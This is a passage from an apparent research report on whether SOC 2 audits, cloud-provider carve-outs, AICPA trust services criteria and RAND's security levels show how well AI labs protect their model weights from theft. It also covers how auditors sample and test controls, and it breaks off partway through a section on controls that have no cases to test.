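Some audit guidance starts from the model instead of the product. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, produced *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) for audits of companies that develop and train AI models. Auditors who follow it obtain the company's existing reports, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, and confirm that their scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. They also check that independent audits happen at least once a year and cover material changes, such as new model architectures.

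For its review of secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors obtain a complete inventory of the models the company developed or modified during the period. They compare it with the company's training job logs, repositories and deployment pipelines, which may reveal models missing from the inventory. Checking against the company's own records is a stronger test of completeness than reading a description for omissions.

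The guidelines still do not cover everything an outsider would want to know about theft. The auditors count each model once, even though it may exist in hundreds of copies. The Cloud Security Alliance asks whether the company signs its weights and checkpoints, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment. These measures help detect tampering but do not stop anyone from copying the files. The AICPA does not require SOC 2 auditors to follow these guidelines, so a lab can receive a favourable SOC 2 opinion even if its training environment was not examined.

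Readers of a report can also ask for a wider boundary. KPMG suggests that management discuss the scope with the intended readers before engaging the auditor, to make the report more useful. A government department about to buy a lab's services could use that discussion to ask the lab to include its research storage and training cluster. The lab could refuse, but it would at least have to do so openly.

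### What the unpublished reports could settle

Some of the uncertainty would disappear if outsiders could read the labs' confidential SOC 2 reports. The infrastructure inventory might list the training cluster and research storage, or management might have expressly excluded them. The data section might list the weights as a separate class with its own access rules. The report would also identify the suppliers whose controls the lab relies on, and might show whether those suppliers include the companies that resell its models.

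The tests in a Type II report would be particularly helpful because their descriptions might specify which systems the auditor checked. For example, the auditor might sample departed employees and check when each lost access. If that test covered research storage, it would be evidence about the copies of the weights that a product-based boundary tends to miss. A test of only the production servers wouldn't show whether those copies were inside the boundary.

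Even so, a reader with the full report might not be able to tell whether research storage falls inside the boundary. A lab that used METR's wording would include everything that "directly" supports its service. Research storage holds the files from which the lab makes its product, but customer requests never pass through it. The reader would have to ask the lab, and the auditor's opinion would not cover the reply.

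## How the reports treat cloud providers

AI labs rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, so even if a lab's examination covers research storage, the disks may belong to another company. The provider's staff guard the building, replace broken disks and maintain the software that keeps customers' machines separate. A failure in any of this work could let a thief reach model weights, but the lab's auditor usually tests none of it.

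### Which suppliers count

A supplier is a subservice organization if the company needs the supplier's controls to meet the criteria, and other suppliers are only vendors. The accounting firm Schneider Downs quotes AICPA's 2022 guide, which defines a subservice organization as one that "performs controls that are necessary, in combination with controls at the service organization".

A lab relies on its cloud provider's controls because one of the SOC 2 criteria requires limits on physical access to the servers, and the lab cannot control access to a building it does not run. An agency that supplies the lab with temporary engineers counts as a vendor, because the engineers work under the lab's managers and follow its access rules, so the lab relies on its own controls. Linford & Co gives a similar example.

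Many suppliers are harder to classify. METR names AWS as its only subservice organization and lists several other suppliers as software, including Auth0 for identity and access management, GitHub for source code, Hugging Face for access to models and datasets, and Datadog for monitoring. METR uses Datadog to detect threats, and one of METR's six commitments to users is to run intrusion detection. A strict reader of AICPA's definition might therefore count Datadog as a subservice organization. METR may have judged that its own controls, such as its quarterly access reviews, were enough.

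How management classifies a supplier affects what readers learn about it. Schellman, another audit firm, tells clients that they must disclose the services of any subservice organization, whichever method they use to report on it. If management classes a supplier as a vendor, the auditor's opinion contains no condition about that supplier, and readers may see only a product name in a table. The company that runs an AI lab's login system would deserve particular attention, because an attacker who could issue valid logins might not need to defeat any other defence.

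### The carve-out method

AICPA (2022) lets management choose how to treat a subservice organization. Under the carve-out method, which METR used for AWS, management describes what the supplier does but leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. Insight Assurance states that it did not evaluate the design or operation of AWS's controls, and that METR's description does not disclose those controls.

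Management then lists the types of control that it assumes the supplier operates. AICPA calls these complementary subservice organization controls. METR lists two:

- AWS maintains physical security over the data centres that host METR's infrastructure.
- AWS destroys the physical assets that hosted the production environment.

This is a short list for a company that rents so much. METR also uses AWS for storage, databases, logging, permission management and the software that starts and stops its evaluation machines. It says it chose a managed platform partly to avoid the complexity of running its own network, and that the platform in effect puts a firewall around its applications. METR even makes AWS responsible for "designing and configuring" METR's system architecture within AWS, which cloud customers normally do themselves.

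All of this depends on AWS's software enforcing the permissions that METR sets and keeping other customers out. A flaw in that software, or an AWS administrator with too much access, could expose METR's data without anyone entering a building. METR's list of assumed controls covers neither danger. AWS could therefore have applied both controls on the list perfectly on the day in question while another control that METR needed just as much had failed. A lab that copied this list for its model weights would cover stolen disks but leave out remote attacks on the provider.

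According to Linford & Co, a company that uses the carve-out method must also obtain the supplier's SOC report or other evidence, determine that the assumed controls exist and work, and document this review as one of its own controls. METR's management reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, or delegates the task, and monitors AWS's services through its daily work. In a Type II examination, the auditor could ask for the record of the annual review, which would show that somebody at METR had read AWS's report. The auditor would still have no evidence of its own about AWS.

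This is why Insight Assurance's opinion on METR holds only "if the subservice organization applied the complementary controls" that METR assumed. The opinion also depends on METR's own controls having operated. A Type II examination would remove that second condition, because the auditor would test those controls, but it would leave the condition about AWS, the subservice organization.

Insight Assurance's SOC 3 report on OpenAI's API for late 2022 carves out Microsoft Azure in the same way. Carve-outs in SOC 3 reports raised enough questions that AICPA staff addressed them in a set of answers for auditors, which Tysiac announced in the Journal of Accountancy. A SOC 2 report with a carve-out still shows how the auditor tested the company's review of its supplier, but OpenAI's public report omits all tests. It therefore gives readers no evidence about Azure's defences, and none they could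 check about how OpenAI monitored them.

### Controls that customers must operate

Companies make similar assumptions about their customers. A complementary user entity control is a control that the customer must operate for the company to meet its commitments. An AI lab might assume, for example, that its API customers keep their access keys secret.

A lab that rents machines is itself a customer. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* (2024) is a useful example. Although the report is restricted, anyone can download it from the website of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. Digital Realty rents out space in data centres, and Schellman's examination covered 18 of its German buildings for all of 2023. For each customer, Digital Realty keeps a list of the people at that customer who may approve access requests. Guards issue badges based on those approvals and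 cancel a badge when an authorized person asks them to.

If a lab fails to report that a technician has left, the technician's badge may keep working even though Digital Realty has followed its procedure exactly. Digital Realty's auditor would have no exception to record. The lab's auditor might not check the badge, because the lab's report assigns physical security to the data centre. Each company would then be relying on the other for a control that neither auditor had tested.

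### The inclusive method

Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's relevant controls together with the company's. According to Linford & Co, the supplier's management must sign its own assertion, which goes into the report beside the company's, and give the auditor a letter of representation. The description must also explain which processes the supplier performs and which further suppliers it uses for them. The auditor tests samples at the supplier and must be independent of both companies. Linford & Co compares the result to two SOC reports in one and considers it the stronger kind of report because all the relevant controls are tested and reported in a single document.

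The inclusive method would suit model weights particularly well because the auditor could sample from the lab's own cluster. The auditor might pick ten disks that the provider had removed from the cluster and ask for proof of their destruction, or ask which of the provider's administrators could have reached the cluster's machines. A large cloud provider's auditor samples from the provider's whole business, and those samples may not include anything from the cluster that holds the weights.

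The largest cloud providers, often called hyperscalers, rarely agree to take part. They have too many customers to give each one's auditor interviews, records and signed letters, and every visit would risk exposing information about other customers. Instead, they commission one standard report and give it to every customer. The compliance company Scytale says that the carve-out method is more common because the inclusive method costs more and demands more of the supplier. A company may also avoid the inclusive method because it doesn't want to answer to customers for exceptions that the auditor finds at the supplier, and Schellman asks clients whether they are ready to do so.

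Linford & Co reports that, under AICPA guidance, the inclusive method is easier when the two companies are related or have agreed by contract in advance to a combined description. An AI lab that commits billions of dollars to one provider has far more bargaining power than an ordinary customer, so it could ask for auditor access before it signs. Pressing for that access will be harder once the lab has moved its weights onto the provider's machines.

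### The case for carve-outs

A carve-out can be a sensible division of labour. Scytale argues that if a supplier's own SOC 2 report covers the service a company uses, there is no need to duplicate the work. The provider's auditor also returns each year and can employ specialists in data centres and cloud software. An accounting firm hired to examine a lab's API might test the same controls less well on a short visit.

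AWS's reports show how much a standard examination can cover. According to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026), the latest reports cover 188 services over twelve months. AWS's SOC 2 report addresses security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, while METR's addresses only security. Someone who reads both may well learn more about AWS's defences than about METR's.

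The argument depends on the two reports fitting together and on somebody checking that they do.

### Where the chain can break

A company's SOC report and its cloud provider's may cover different periods. METR's auditor judged its controls as of 1 August 2025, a date covered by two sets of AWS reports. *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* announces reports covering 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025, and the spring 2026 reports cover 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026.

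If a lab's report covered July 2025 to June 2026, readers would have no examination of AWS for the last three months until a later AWS report appeared, because AWS's spring reports stop at the end of March. Companies often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, an unaudited statement by the supplier's management that nothing important has changed since its last report.

A provider's report may also not cover the services and buildings a lab uses. The number of services covered by AWS's reports rose from 185 to 188 between the two sets, and a lab that uses a new service should check whether the auditor has examined it yet. Digital Realty lists the addresses of the 18 buildings in its description and advises customers to ask which data centre serves them, because the description is irrelevant to customers in any other building. If a lab's report named only a "data centre provider", readers could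 not tell whether the provider's report covered the lab's building.

A client's suppliers can have suppliers of their own, including cloud providers. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, describes an auditor who discovers two weeks into the work that a client's payroll service runs on a large cloud provider missing from the system description. The auditor catches the omission before the report comes out, but the team has to rewrite the description and obtain another SOC report and a bridge letter.

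Digital Realty states that no subservice organizations were relevant to its examination, which would make it the end of such a chain. But it also lists ServiceNow, an outside cloud system, among its supporting applications and uses it for security access and authorization, among other tasks. Digital Realty may be right not to count ServiceNow as a subservice organization, because the badge system itself runs on servers at its own sites. However, management at every company in the chain decides which vendors count as subservice organizations, and someone who reads only the lab's report sees just the first of those decisions.

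A lab's report can also omit problems that auditors found at its provider. Digital Realty's report contains management's responses to exceptions that Schellman found in its tests. A lab that rented space in those buildings and carved out Digital Realty would not have to repeat the exceptions in its own report.

### Weights on other companies' machines

When a lab rents a cluster from a large cloud provider, the lab's weights become customer data that the provider has promised to protect, and the provider's auditor tests the controls behind that promise. The commitments in the lab's own report mostly concern other people's data, so the provider's report may be more relevant to weight theft for the part of the defence that the provider runs. The lab still decides which employees and programs have permission to open the files, and the provider's auditor does not assess those decisions.

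Some newer companies that rent out clusters of AI chips lease their space from a data-centre operator, so a lab that uses them depends on both companies. The report for Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, covers suites or cabinets, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It excludes customers' data and the cables that connect customers' equipment. Digital Realty's main security commitment is to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards" of physical protection. The cluster company's own report would have to cover everything else, including the servers, the network and the separation of one customer from another.

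A newer operator may have only a Type I report, or none. Linford & Co recommends that customers consider a contractual right to audit such a supplier, and regards the inclusive method as appropriate when a supplier has no report or other assurance of its own. A small operator that wants a lab's business also has more reason to cooperate than AWS or Microsoft does. Labs may therefore find the inclusive method easiest to obtain from newer operators, where it is also most useful because other evidence is lacking.

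Copies of a model inside a cloud provider's own model service raise a different problem, because the provider's SOC 2 report may be the one that covers the service. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, which falls under Microsoft's SOC 2 report. Salesforce, which passes that report on to its own customers, gives the report period as 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025. AWS's system description likewise includes Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies.

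When a cloud provider sells a lab's model under its own name, the lab's auditor has little reason to examine the provider's copies of the weights. The provider's auditor judges its controls against its commitments to customers, who care about their own prompts and files. The lab is a business partner here, rather than a customer as it would be on a rented cluster, and neither examination need address what the provider promised the lab about the weights. Many of the same controls would protect the weights anyway, since an intruder who can't reach the servers can't copy anything from them. But a reader would need the contract between the two companies, or a specific commitment in the provider's report, to know that anyone had assessed the protection of the weights themselves.

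A lab that owns its cloud could avoid most of these difficulties. Google trains and serves its models largely in its own data centres, so a single auditor could in principle examine how the weights are protected, from physical security to the API, without another company's permission. But management still sets the system boundary and can leave out other parts of the group. Digital Realty's report, for instance, excludes its subsidiaries' services, and those of its joint ventures unless it states otherwise.

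### What a reader has to collect

To follow the protection of one copy of the weights through a chain of carve-outs, a reader needs:

- the lab's full SOC 2 report, with its list of subservice organizations and the controls it assumes they operate
- each supplier's SOC 2 report for the same period, covering the service and the building that the lab actually uses
- the supplier's test results, to match each assumed control with a control that an auditor tested and to look for exceptions
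- the supplier's list of controls that customers must operate, and evidence that the lab operates them
- the same documents for each supplier's own subservice organizations, and bridge letters for any months that no report covers

In June 2026, AWS began offering its SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports in OSCAL, a machine-readable format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available* (2026). If labs did the same, a program could help match the controls that a lab assumes AWS has with those that AWS's auditor tested. A person would still have to judge whether two differently worded controls provide the same protection.

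Getting the documents is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. AWS's customers can download its SOC 2 report from a self-service portal. Salesforce reproduces Microsoft's terms for the Azure OpenAI report, which allow readers to use it only to evaluate the service for their own company or its affiliates. Readers may not pass it to anyone else without Microsoft's consent. A researcher would have no right to use the report to study the security of OpenAI's weights. The researcher could compare the public SOC 3 reports of a lab and its cloud provider, but could not match a control that the lab assumed the provider had with a test of that control.

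## What the criteria demand against state attackers

The lab's auditor and the cloud provider's auditor both use AICPA's trust services criteria. However many reports a reader collects from the lab and its suppliers, they are evidence of resistance to a foreign intelligence service only if the criteria require that resistance or management has promised it.

### The nine series

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) groups its 33 security criteria into nine series, CC1 to CC9. CC stands for "common criteria", because the series apply to all five categories in the title. The first five series contain the 17 principles of the COSO framework, and AICPA added the other 16 criteria to cover systems and suppliers.

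| Series | Subject | An example of how it could bear on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Ethics, oversight and staff | Background checks on people who can reach the weights |
| CC2 | Communication and information | Telling staff how to report a suspected theft |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | Deciding who might steal the weights, and how |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | Simulated attacks and internal audits |
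| CC5 | Choice of controls | Making sure nobody can approve their own access |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | Limiting who can open, copy or carry away the files |
| CC7 | System operations | Noticing an intruder and responding |
| CC8 | Change management | Catching new code that would leak the weights |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | Checking the suppliers and partners that hold copies |

The AICPA's definition of security covers "theft or other unauthorized removal of information", which includes the theft of model weights. But none of the 33 criteria specifies how capable an attacker the controls should be able to stop.

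### Outcomes instead of instructions

The AICPA writes each criterion as a result to achieve and leaves the method to management. Under CC6.7, for example, a company must limit who can transmit, move or remove information, and must protect that information in transit.

METR lists three controls under CC6.7. It encrypts portable devices, manages mobile devices centrally, and encrypts sensitive data it sends over public networks. These measures stop outsiders from reading a lost laptop or a tapped connection, but they would not stop someone with access to a file from sending it out over an encrypted connection.

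Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a quite different approach, in which the company limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Weights are large files, so a low limit makes theft slow. As a hypothetical example, copying out a terabyte of weights would take under three hours at 100 megabytes per second but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

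An AI lab could list either set of controls under CC6.7 and receive a favourable opinion if its promises to customers were modest enough.

The points of focus narrow the choice a little. One for CC6.7 is data loss prevention, which uses tools to restrict people's ability to send information out. But the AICPA does not require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each point, and management may adapt the points or consider others instead.

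In practice, the points of focus matter more than the word "optional" suggests. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) calls them "a range of considerations" but tells companies and auditors to work through the points that AICPA revised in 2022 and build them into the report. EY warned clients that they might have to change their controls to comply with the revised guidance. An auditor will probably ask why a lab has ignored a relevant point, but the lab can still pass if it has a good answer.

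### Four series and a thief

The risk assessment series, CC3, matters most because the choice of controls depends on it. A company has to state its objectives clearly, identify the risks to them, and decide how to manage those risks. The AICPA's points of focus include listing information assets, judging how critical each one is, and considering malicious threats. They also allow management to accept a risk. A lab could therefore identify theft by a state, conclude that preventing it would cost too much, and record that it accepts the risk.

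The way a lab scores risks can also leave state attackers unaddressed, even if no one decides to exclude them. METR rates each risk by likelihood and impact, and its management creates tasks for risks that score highly on both. Although this is sensible for everyday risks, a lab that used it might rate a targeted state operation as severe but unlikely in any given year, and the method would then not require any action.

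The eight access criteria in CC6 cover logins, granting and removing access, entry to buildings, disposal of equipment, outside threats, movement of information and malicious software. CC6.3 is especially relevant to weights because it has a company consider "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their jobs require. But management decides what each job requires, so a lab might meet CC6.3 whether 30 or 300 of its researchers can copy the weights.

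Under CC7, a company watches its systems for signs of malicious acts and responds to what it finds. One point of focus mentions stolen login details and unauthorized actions by authorized staff, and a weight theft could plausibly involve either. METR's controls include intrusion detection, a log management tool and alerts that go off at set thresholds, though a patient attacker may stay below them. CC7 also covers recovery from incidents, but recovery does little after a weight theft because nothing a lab does to its own systems will remove the thief's copy.

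CC9.1, one of the two criteria in CC9, concerns business disruption. A weight theft need not cause any, because the lab's own copies keep running. One of the criterion's points of focus is insurance, which METR has. Insurance could compensate a lab for a theft but would not protect anyone from what the thief did with the model.

CC9.2 is more useful because it requires the company to assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners. These could include cloud companies and outside evaluators that hold copies of the weights beyond the system boundary. METR relies on written agreements and a yearly review of critical vendors. Anthropic says third parties hosting its models must have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders, audit logs and simulated attacks. Either approach could satisfy CC9.2.

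### What the controls have to achieve

Many of the criteria end with "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, the AICPA interprets these objectives as the company's service commitments and system requirements. Commitments can appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as privacy notices. System requirements can also come from relevant laws and industry guidelines.

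A lab can keep its usual commitments even if a thief copies its weights from a training cluster that holds no customer data. The theft might not count as a security incident, because CC7.3 applies that term only to events that have caused, or could cause, a failure to meet the company's objectives. On a serving fleet, an intruder who reached the weights could probably have reached customers' prompts too, so the event would qualify. On the training cluster, the lab could classify even a very serious theft as a security event but not an incident. Its staff would surely respond anyway, but the criterion would not require them to.

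Some commitments are also easier to keep than they sound. METR's promise to scan for weaknesses, for example, requires only running the tools, so a company can keep it even during a successful break-in.

Model weights can still enter the examination in several ways:

- A law or an industry guideline that required labs to protect their weights could become a system requirement.
- A lab's public promise to protect its weights might count as a commitment, although the lab could argue that the promise was not about the service its customers buy.
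- Management could add the confidentiality category, which covers trade secrets and other intellectual property, and designate the weights as confidential.

The third option is the simplest because it requires no new law and no argument about who received a promise. Readers of a lab's report should check what management has designated as confidential.

### Confidence is not strength

"Reasonable assurance" describes the auditor's confidence. Readers can easily mistake it for a level of security, but it doesn't indicate how strong an attacker the company could resist.

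Auditors add to the confusion by using the same term in their opinions for what the controls achieve. This second use is closer to a judgement about attackers, but it still depends on what management has promised and which risks it has identified.

One hypothetical lab protects its weights with passwords and codes sent to employees' phones. Its auditor tests these controls over a full year and finds no exceptions. A second hypothetical lab keeps its weights on an isolated network and requires two people to approve each request for access. Its auditor finds three requests with no written reason. The first lab has the cleaner report, but the second lab's weights are probably much harder to steal. Testing twice as many logins would make the first lab's auditor more confident that employees used their passwords and codes, but it wouldn't make the weights any safer.

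### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, sets out a scale of attackers for model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates whether attackers of different abilities, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels and recommends preliminary benchmarks for them.

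A lab at SL1 can stop amateurs. At SL2, it should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets, and at SL3, organized cybercrime groups and insiders. At SL4, it should withstand ordinary operations by capable states, and at SL5, operations by a state that has made the lab a top priority.

RAND regards existing security frameworks as strong foundations for a security plan, but says AI labs and policymakers lack a shared language for describing threats and the security they want. A SOC 2 report doesn't provide one, so two readers can agree on every control in it and still disagree about whether the lab could keep out a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

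Since 2024, work on the scale has concentrated on its highest level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They do not promise that even this level of defence will hold.

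The first revision of the standard deals with measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. In practice, a SOC 2 examination covers at most about a year, so a lab could receive several favourable opinions before it finished the work SL5 requires. The auditor would have no reason to mention the unfinished work unless management had promised it.

*Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. If this one expert's guess is roughly right, labs can hold favourable SOC 2 opinions even though a determined state could steal their weights.

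### The attackers Anthropic left out

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it means to stop. Under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic applied the standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed this protection.

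The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks that exploit unknown software flaws.

Anthropic also excluded many insiders from its standard. It committed to guarding against "basic" insiders, whom it defined as those without access to systems that process model weights. The standard did not cover employees who had such access or could request it, or insiders working for a state.

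Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It did not claim that its defences would hold against them. The argument for excluding them weakens as models improve, because a state that gained little from one model might gain a great deal from its successor. It also leaves out other reasons to keep weights from a rival state, such as their commercial value.

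Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related roles, within the 5% to 10% expected under the standard. No trust services criterion sets a figure for security staff.

Anthropic listed its SOC 2 Type II report among its existing attestations and audits, but did not say whether the service auditor had examined the new controls. It also said that separate third-party audits of an early ASL-3 design had led to suggestions for improvement. Nothing public therefore connected Anthropic's statement about attackers to the service auditor's opinion on its controls.

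### One login at four levels

Multi-factor login shows how far apart these standards are. CC6.1 requires a company to have access controls that protect its information assets, and a point of focus for CC6.6 suggests additional credentials for people who log in from outside the system, but AICPA does not mention multi-factor login by name in CC6. METR lists a control under CC6.1 that accepts either a username and password or an authorized SSH key for its production network. A lab that also required a six-digit phone code would exceed this control's requirements.

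RAND defines its security levels by attacker, so a reader can work out roughly what protection a login would need at each level. An assessor would use RAND's detailed benchmarks instead.

| Standard | What the login has to withstand | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| CC6 | The risks that management has identified | A password, perhaps with a phone code |
| SL3 | Skilled phishing and dishonest employees | A physical security key, an approved laptop and a second person's approval |
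| SL4 | State hackers who exploit unknown flaws in the login system itself | A separate login system and dedicated machines, cut off from the office network |
| SL5 | Tampered hardware, break-ins and recruited or coerced employees | Hardware from a controlled supply chain in a guarded building, with no login that lets anyone export the weights |

A phone code fails at SL3 because an attacker can set up a fake login page, collect the code and use it on the real page within seconds. A modern security key checks the address of the page and will not work on a fake one. But a key does not stop its rightful owner from copying the weights, so the lab also needs someone else to approve access.

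To access Anthropic's model weights, an employee has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the access expires automatically. These controls make it harder for one employee to steal the weights alone, even though Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover insiders with access.

At SL4, the attacker may not need to trick anyone, because a flaw in the login software could let them in without a key. At SL5, the login becomes a small part of the defence. The attacker might tamper with the keys before delivery or recruit both of the people who approve access, so the lab would have to design its facilities to prevent even a valid login from releasing the whole file.

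An auditor could find that every one of these logins met CC6. The favourable opinion would read the same in each case.

### Writing the attacker into the commitments

The criteria are flexible enough that a weak login can pass, but management can also set a much higher standard. A lab could commit to protecting the weights of its most capable models from theft by organized criminal groups and by its own employees. The auditor would then have to judge the controls against that commitment, without any change to AICPA's criteria.

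The promise would affect all four series most relevant to weight theft. Under CC3, management would have to identify how state attackers might get in. A phone code would probably no longer be a suitable design under CC6. An attempt to steal the weights would become a security incident under CC7 if it could have succeeded. Under CC9, the review of suppliers would have to include any that held copies of the weights. Anthropic has already done much of this work for ASL-3 by listing its attackers, six main routes of attack and the controls meant to block them.

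This approach would also help readers of the public SOC 3 report. They could see from its commitments which attackers the lab had promised to resist, without learning how the lab would resist them.

The promise would have to be precise enough to audit. An accountant cannot test the claim that "no state could steal our weights", because nobody knows everything a leading intelligence service can do. The lab would have to turn its aim into narrower claims, for example that no single employee can export the weights, or that a named team of expert attackers tried to steal them and failed. RAND's benchmarks could help the lab write these claims, and the lab could also formally add stricter outside criteria to the examination.

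A bigger difficulty is that management has little reason to make the promise. A lab that commits to stopping criminal gangs risks a bad opinion from its auditor if its controls fall short, while one that promises only to encrypt customers' data can pass easily. Customers who compare the two opinions may prefer the lab that promised less.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found a similar problem with voluntary schemes. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and outlined three possible regimes for AI. Only the one the government would enforce by law sets explicit goals for protection against states. They rate the security of a voluntary industry certification as medium-low, partly because its organizers might weaken the requirements to attract members. A lab that writes its own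 SOC 2 commitments has even more freedom than a member of such a scheme.

A large customer could supply some of the missing pressure. The AICPA counts promises in written contracts as commitments, including those tailored to one customer. A government department could therefore refuse to buy a lab's services unless the contract named the attackers the lab would protect its weights from. The department would also have to insist that the examination cover this promise, because a report for all customers may include only the promises the lab makes to all of them.

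## Testing controls that rarely operate

If a Type II examination covers a lab's promise to protect its weights, the auditor has to test the controls that support it. The usual tests work best on controls that operate often and leave records, such as closing the accounts of departing employees. But several of the controls that matter most in a weight theft operate only a few times a year, or never.

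### How an auditor tests a control

Suppose a lab requires a second person to approve every request for access to its model weights. The auditor first defines the population, which is the full set of items it wants to draw a conclusion about. Here, that is every access request during the year. The lab then supplies a list of requests from its ticketing system.

Before choosing items from the list, the auditor has to check that it is complete. The auditor might watch an engineer run the search to make sure nobody filters the results, and then compare the list with the accounts that can open the weights. An account with no matching request would mean the list has a gap or somebody skipped the procedure. MNCPA's *PR Prompts* (2024), a newsletter from Minnesota's society of accountants, describes the checklist that peer reviewers use for SOC 2 work. One item is whether the auditor evaluated how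 the company made sure that information from its software tools was accurate and complete.

The auditor then chooses which items to test. The *Thematic review* from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists three options, which are to test every item, pick specific ones, or draw a sample. The standard from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires that every item in the population have a chance of being sampled. If the auditor cannot test a chosen item in any suitable way, it must count that item as a failure of the control. A lab would therefore gain nothing by losing the record of an approval. The British and Australian rules are for financial audits, but the same reasoning applies to access requests.

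Finally, the auditor tests the chosen items using one or more of four procedures, which OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) defines before its list of tests. For the lab's access requests, they might look like this:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks managers how they decide whether to approve a request.
- Observation: the auditor watches a manager handle one.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the record of a request and looks for the second person's approval.
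- Re-performance: the auditor carries out the control again, for example by submitting a request without a second approval to see whether the system refuses it.

Inquiry is the weakest of the four testing methods because the auditor is taking the company's word. Under the peer review checklist, an auditor needs more than inquiry to conclude that a control operated. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed or heavily automated reports may still rely too much on inquiry, and advises companies to ask an auditor about its sampling procedures before hiring it.

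Every test in OneMeta's report is an inspection, sometimes combined with an inquiry. The auditor, Insight Assurance, records no observation or re-performance. Inspection is often sensible. For example, reading a firewall's rules is a good way to learn what it blocks. But Insight Assurance also inspected OneMeta's incident response plan "to determine that" the company logged, tracked and resolved its security incidents, although a plan can only show what employees are supposed to do.

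### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a control fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the auditor tests *n* cases at random from a large population. Each case has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, so the chance that the auditor sees no exceptions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the control fails 5% of the time and the auditor tests 25 cases, the chance of missing the problem is 0.95^25, or about 28%.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean sample. Statisticians usually choose the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance of occurring, and call it a 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

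| Cases tested, all clean | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 53% |
| 12 | 54% | 22% |
| 25 | 28% | 11% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests that an auditor who relies mainly on a sample might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less, while one who has other evidence might tolerate 10% or more. SOC 2 auditors follow AICPA's standards instead, but these rates show the kind of precision that accountants normally look for. In the table, 5% corresponds to a sample of about 60, and 10% to a little over 25.

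These rates are reasonable for payments because, as the PCAOB points out, a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper. An honest engineer in a hurry may also have made an unapproved copy of the weights, but the copy could be the theft that the control was meant to prevent. If a lab exported weights 500 times in a year and one export was a theft, the failure rate would be 0.2%, and a random sample of 25 would miss the theft 95% of the time, so the auditor should check all 500. The PCAOB gives similar advice for account balances, telling auditors to individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling.

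The formula also assumes that failures don't depend on who makes the request. A thief can choose an approver who never reads requests, or a weekend when nobody senior is working. A control that works in 99% of ordinary cases may therefore fail under the conditions a thief chooses.

Readers of OneMeta's report can rarely do this arithmetic, because Insight Assurance usually writes only that it tested "a sample". It gives a sample size for just one control, the removal of departing workers' access within seven business days. It checked two people, and OneMeta had missed the deadline for both. If the true failure rate were below 22%, two failures out of two would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A tiny sample can therefore expose a control that usually fails, but two clean results would have been almost no evidence that the control was reliable. The auditor must still judge whether the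 failures affect its opinion.

### Controls with no occasion to operate

Sometimes the auditor has no cases to test. Insight Assurance examined OneMeta, which sells AI translation, for the period from August to October 2024. It marked 20 entries "No testing performed", and after removing repeats, these cover all or part of nine controls.

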